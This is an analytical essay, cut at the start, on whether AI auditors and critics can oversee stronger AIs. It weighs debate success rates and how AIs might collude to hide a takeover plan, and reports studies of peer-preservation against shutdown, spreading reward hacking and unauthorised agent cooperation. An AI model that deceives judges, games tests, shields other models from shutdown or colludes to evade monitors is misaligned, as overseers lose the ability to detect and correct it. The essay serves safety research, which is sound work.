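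When they weakened the judge further, the critic began to invent quotations from the author's answer. Letting the author reply helped here, whereas in Elasky's experiment nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. Replies probably help more once a critic has learned to bluff, so it would be a mistake to drop them to save money.

### When the overseer falls further behind

Karnofsky wrote that many people who expect alignment to succeed picture developers aligning AI slightly more capable than humans, using it to train something slightly more capable again, and so on. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this kind of nested oversight would work. They modelled oversight as a game between unequal players and measured ability in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess players. A player rated 400 points higher should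 score about ten times as much as the opponent.

When the overseen system is 400 points ahead in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code, and 9.4% for a wargame. All four rates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger. These figures come from curves fitted to simple games, so the ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages. They support using debate rather than the alternatives, and taking small steps in ability rather than large ones. But even at a constant 51.7%, oversight would succeed across two such gaps in a row only about 27% of the time if the outcomes were independent.

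### If people cannot referee well

Karnofsky did not assume that adjudication would work, and he suggested several fallbacks for Magma. The most promising is to turn disputes into questions that an objective test can settle, though no such test can settle the King Lear problem. Elasky's critics often helped by giving an input on which a program failed. In Liu's study, judges who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive. This is only a correlation, but requiring critics to produce a failing test would keep them from winning by being long-winded.

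Magma could also rely on high-precision auditors. Karnofsky had in mind systems that developers have strong reason to think are aligned, or very capable ones trained to raise only the most important alarms. None of these experiments tested such a system, and high precision is hard to achieve when deception is rare. Suppose that one piece of work in 1,000 is deceptive, and that an auditor catches half of these and wrongly flags one sound piece in 1,000. In 100,000 pieces of work, it will raise about 50 true alarms and 100 false ones. Each alarm then has a one-in-three chance of being true, which easily justifies an investigation, but somebody still has to work out which ones are. For nine alarms in ten to be true, the auditor could wrongly flag only about one sound piece in 18,000.

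Kenton's results are a problem for the plan to count warnings from many less reliable auditors. Early in training the critic often conceded that an answer was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. If every auditor objects to everything, developers can't learn anything from the number of objections. Karnofsky's proposal to penalise some auditors heavily for false alarms would help, but developers can apply the penalty only where they know which alarms are false. They would have to train auditors on cases with known answers and hope that the auditors also avoid false alarms in other cases.

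Karnofsky argues that a flood of unresolvable disputes would itself be a warning. It would certainly be a reason to slow down, though honest AIs might also disagree about questions that people can't follow. The greater weakness of his argument is that a judge fooled by an AI doesn't notice that anything is unresolved. Most of Liu's judges could not tell which side was manipulating them. In Kenton's runs without a critic, the judge approved more and more of the answers as they got worse, so a developer who lacked the true answers would have thought they were improving.

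## Whether the AIs would side with one another

Adjudication helps only if an auditor reports a problem. Karnofsky's other main worry was what he called "advanced collusion", in which an auditor notices a serious problem but keeps quiet because it would gain more by doing so.

In Karnofsky's story, one AI proposes a plan that would end with humans losing control of the world, and Magma asks a group of other AIs to criticise it. One critic sees the danger but says nothing about it, because it also sees that the AIs in charge afterwards would return the favour, perhaps by rebuilding it or giving it the reward it had passed up.

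The plan can succeed even if some critics never notice how they would benefit, because those critics may not be capable enough to notice the danger either. The proposer needs every critic that notices the danger to notice the benefit too. Some critics might notice both and report the danger anyway, because they care only about the next few hours or because they really are aligned. Karnofsky thought the proposer would find these critics hard to deal with. It might still deceive them, or make it hard for people to tell whether their criticisms were valid.

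### How AIs could strike such a bargain

The critic gives up a reward now in return for one that may come much later, and no court will enforce the agreement. Karnofsky suggested three ways AIs could get around this problem. The simplest is that they share a goal. If all powerful AIs wanted the total reward given to AIs to be high, the critic would help bring about a world run by AIs without being promised anything. He compared this to people who die for their country.

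AIs with different goals would need to make a deal before siding with one another. They might exchange promises in messages that people don't notice or can't decipher. Strangers normally have little reason to trust each other's promises, but an AI that can inspect another's internal states, or reason accurately about them, may be able to tell whether the other AI would keep its promise. Developers can make such deals harder to reach by showing some AI auditors only part of another system's output.

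The third route requires no contact between the AIs. An AI might suspect that other AIs are running it in a simulation to see whether it cooperates, and stay silent in case they reward cooperation. Bargains between parties that only reason about each other are called acausal trade. Karnofsky thought it was an open question how likely advanced AIs are to engage in it.

Whether AIs would side with one another depends largely on whether their goals are about themselves. Karnofsky called such goals "indexical". An AI that wants to control many paperclips itself gains nothing from a world full of paperclips after it is shut down. Developers often replace their models regardless of how the models behave, so this AI may do best by collecting the reward available now, which an auditor gets by reporting misbehavior by other AIs. An AI that wants the world to contain many paperclips, no matter who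 controls them, can accept a bad score or even its own shutdown if that makes such a world more likely.

An AI with goals about itself could still collude, though. The critic's reward for colluding may include being rebuilt, and if it regards the rebuilt version as itself, it still has something to gain. An AI with goals about the world, on the other hand, has no reason to help another AI that wants a different world, unless the two can make a deal.

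Karnofsky also worried about collusion across time, where an AI behaves well in a test so that developers will trust some later AI, which then rewards it. To discourage this, he proposed a test in which Magma places an AI in a virtual environment that it could seize, and commits to spending $10 million on running the environment and then shutting everything down, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants power can either take $10 million worth of it now or behave well and hope that a later AI rewards it. This seems a good test for an AI with modest or selfish goals, but $10 million might not tempt an AI with plans for the whole world very much.

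### How large the payback must be

In a hypothetical case with eleven critics, a critic that reports gets a reward R for certain, while one that stays silent gets a benefit B only if the other ten also stay silent. If each of those ten independently stays silent with probability p, silence is worth p^10 × B on average, so it beats reporting only when B is greater than R/p^10.

When p is 0.9, all ten stay silent 35% of the time, so the payback has to be about 2.9 times the reward. When p is 0.5, it has to be about 1,000 times the reward. Extra critics help a lot. With fifty others instead of ten, the payback has to be about 194 times the reward even when p is 0.9.

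But if all the critics reason identically, each can expect the others to do whatever it does, so a payback slightly above the reward is enough, and adding critics doesn't help. Even if a critic thinks there is only a 10% chance that all eleven reason identically, and a 90% chance that the others choose independently with p at 0.5, the payback it needs falls from about 1,000 times the reward to about 10 times. So Magma would want its auditors to differ from one another and to know that they do.

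The example also shows how much the critic's goals matter. An AI that cares about the long-run future of the whole world might value a takeover at far more than 1,000 times the small reward for one good report. An AI that cares only about today's score would put almost no value on what it would gain from a takeover.

Another response to Karnofsky's essay, from late 2022, argued that the likelihood of advanced collusion depends on the scale on which the AIs operate, how different their architectures are and whether their goals are unrelated. It also recommended different precautions depending on whether the AIs follow causal decision theory, under which an agent counts only the effects its own choice would cause. Such an AI would not stay silent merely because its silence is evidence that its copies will stay silent too. In the example, eleven identical critics of this kind could all stay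 silent if each already expected the others to, but they could equally settle on reporting.

### Yudkowsky, Ruthenis and Drexler

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects sufficiently capable AIs to solve this coordination problem. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from AI, he argued that twenty superintelligent AIs would naturally end up cooperating with each other and not with humanity. In one of his examples, an AI that secretly wants staples designs a technology, and an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks the design. The designer commits itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets the design through, and the checker can rely on that commitment if it can verify it. Yudkowsky argues that people cannot take part in such deals because they cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

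In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, Thane Ruthenis similarly expected AIs to ally against humans, while taking seriously the case for playing them off against each other. That case is that AIs misaligned with humanity are probably also misaligned with one another, that they have no loyalty to each other, and that people choose the situations in which they meet.

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) uses a comparison close to Karnofsky's eight-year-old to explain why humans might be left out, with AIs as teachers and humans as kindergarten children. Teachers can run more powerful organisations than the children can, and they draw on a century of other teachers' experience with children, while each child has only a year to work out how teachers behave. AIs might also send each other their internal representations directly, without reducing a messy idea to a word.

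Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, replied later in 2022 that collusion depends on conditions that designers can prevent. He had in mind systems that perform particular tasks at a superhuman level, with limited time and resources, rather than a few general-purpose minds.

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler in the comments that if twenty entities much smarter than you would all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris" in imagining that you can get them to defect. Drexler said that this did not address his proposal, and that dismissing promising approaches calls for "something like a theorem". Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof, and he could believe that relatively weak AIs might fail to cooperate, but he asked what anyone would do with them that would stop stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler suggested using them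 for engineering design, strategic planning and mock attacks, to help people build strong physical defences first, so that whatever stronger AIs then planned would have limited effect.

Others in the discussion asked whether conflicting goals would stop the AIs from siding with one another, which they usually would not. Suppose that two AIs each value controlling the universe at 1 and every other outcome at 0. If people shut them both down, each gets 0. If they defeat humanity together and toss a coin for the universe, each gets 0.5 on average. The coin toss is no better than being shut down only if each AI values the other's victory at -1 instead of 0, which makes the average 0. Yudkowsky granted that two AIs with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but he thought that developers were nowhere near being able to set goals so precisely.

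An AI might also side with humanity against the other AIs. Yudkowsky replied that people could join such an alliance only if they understood the AI well enough to predict it, in which case they could negotiate with a single AI and skip the elaborate arrangement. This seems right about treaties over the distant future but less convincing about auditors, because an auditor rewarded soon after it reports doesn't need to trust anyone's promises.

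Drexler's argument seems better for AIs roughly like those Magma would start with, particularly in large and varied groups. Yudkowsky's is strongest for AIs far beyond human ability that can verify each other's commitments, and for small groups. In a debate, for example, only one other AI has to stay silent, so if p is 0.9, the payback needs to be only 1.1 times the reward.

### Lessons from price-fixing cartels

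Governments have long experience of breaking up secret agreements, and *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how their methods might apply to AI. Collusion is easier when a few parties deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who breaks the agreement. Developers could therefore keep changing which AIs work together, hide the AIs' identities from each other, limit their messages to what the task needs and audit them at random. Using models from different developers should also help, for the same reasons that it helps to have varied auditors.

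The most interesting of these methods is leniency, in which competition authorities spare the first cartel member to confess from punishment, so every member worries that another will confess first. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion because it had revealed the cartel. Magma could copy this by rewarding the first critic to report a problem and penalising those that saw it and kept quiet.

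In the example of the eleven critics, a silent critic might also lose an amount equal to the reward, R, if any other critic reports. With p at 0.9, this penalty raises the payback needed for silence from 2.9 to 4.7 times the reward. The penalty has no effect if the critics all reason identically, because if one stays silent, they all do.

Idowu and colleagues also discuss how AIs might get around these rules. They could take turns colluding and confessing to collect the rewards, or file false reports that take a lot of work to check. Some may collude without internally representing that they are doing so, and would then have nothing to confess. Fines are hard to enforce against a system that somebody can copy or slightly modify and present as new. Limits on communication also hinder useful teamwork. Finally, AIs that took over the world would have no authority left to fear, whereas a cartel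 has to keep operating while the authorities watch it.

### What AIs have done so far

Experiments and incidents from 2026 show AIs cooperating in ways nobody asked for. They might be acting out of loyalty (protecting another AI for that AI's sake), imitating what others do, or bargaining strategically, as in Karnofsky's story. Any of these could keep an auditor from reporting problems, but the remedies differ.

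*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports the behavior that looks most like loyalty. All eight models tested would sometimes act, without instructions, to protect another model from shutdown. This matters for auditing because developers often use models to grade other models. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers' possible explanations were repetition of patterns from human data, a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute, who was not involved in the study, called the idea of solidarity "a bit too anthropomorphic" (AI News, *AI models lie, cheat and steal to protect other models*, 2026).

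A replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, supports Wallich's caution. It confirmed the basic effect in five models, and also that models do more to protect a peer with a good record of cooperation. In four models, it then compared an AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal. The models protected the human about as much as the AI, so the behaviour does not look like loyalty to AIs in particular. The cause is still unknown, and the samples were large enough to confirm the direction of the effect but not its size. Whether a model inflates a grade out of solidarity or misplaced kindness matters little for auditing, but it matters a great deal to the fear of AIs uniting against people, because a model that also protects people is not obviously on the AIs' side.

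Imitation explains more of the cheating in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) than AIs siding with one another does. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of their work, 4% cheated when the record showed only honest work, and 94% cheated when it showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

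The agents do not seem to have copied the cheat for their teammates' sake. A message from the cheater recommending the approach made no difference. Agents copied a cheat nearly as often when it appeared in the record as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84) as when it appeared as a teammate's (84 of 84). Vaid suggests that the accepted cheat acted as permission and showed agents a method that worked. Nobody offered them anything for going along, so the experiments do not show bargaining either.

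One of Vaid's experiments is encouraging for checks and balances. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, even though it ran on the same model as the agents it reviewed. But 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated, nearly all of them after the reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough if other agents can still read it. Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early. When the record didn't show whether a cheat had been accepted, one warning cut the number of cheaters from 61 of 80 to 12, and a second cut it to 2. But in another experiment, where the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

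Vaid's experiments used only one kind of programming task. Most of them ran on a single OpenAI model, and in most of them Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings, since an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites.

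Some AI agents do report each other's misconduct. Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, of which 14% cheated despite instructions not to, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. The technology site tbreak reported that about 24% acted as whistleblowers, warning other agents and filing complaints, but had no tools to stop the cheating. These reports are hard to reconcile with general solidarity among AIs, and an auditor inside Magma would at least have someone to report to.

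The most worrying case occurred outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents cooperated without authorisation in July 2026, and that some risked failing their own tasks to help the group. An agent that gives up its own reward for a common project does part of what Karnofsky feared. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the others. That may be because the agents most likely to find the group were already looking for ways to cheat.

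People disagree about whether to call this collusion. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don’t like* argues that developers train AIs to work together on large projects and should not be surprised when they also work together on projects nobody wanted. A commenter objected that collusion means a secret agreement, and the reply was that these agents had rarely tried to hide from humans. Nobody rewarded the agents for reporting on each other, so they did not face the choice an auditor faces. The essay also distinguishes the ability to collude from the inclination to do so. These agents were strongly inclined to cooperate, but simple precautions could have stopped them, which suggests they were not yet good at evading control.

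None of these cases involves an AI keeping quiet in exchange for a later reward. That is mildly reassuring about the AIs of 2026, although a successful secret bargain would be hard to observe.

### When the balance has to hold

Karnofsky warns that collusion might appear only late, as abilities grow. This is a particular problem for the plan of using each generation of AIs to train a slightly more capable one, because each round brings a new risk that the AIs have become better at evading the checks than at checking each other. If the balance had a 95% chance of holding in each round, independently of the others, it would survive ten rounds only about 60% of the time. At 99%, it would survive about 90% of the time. The odds would probably get worse from round to round, because the AIs get better at coordinating and oversight tends to fail more often as the gap in ability grows.

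Karnofsky therefore hoped that AIs would eventually be able to build "decisively" aligned systems, which would be safe without checks and balances. The sooner they can, the fewer rounds Magma has to rely on those checks. If building such systems takes extraordinary capabilities, Magma will have to rely on the checks for longer, and at the stage when they are least dependable.

A failure might also go unnoticed. In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky described AIs that went from being honest and helpful to only appearing so while they prepared to defeat humanity. Magma could then infer little from a long run of good audits about whether to trust the next one. He thought the most likely cause would be people choosing to move too fast.
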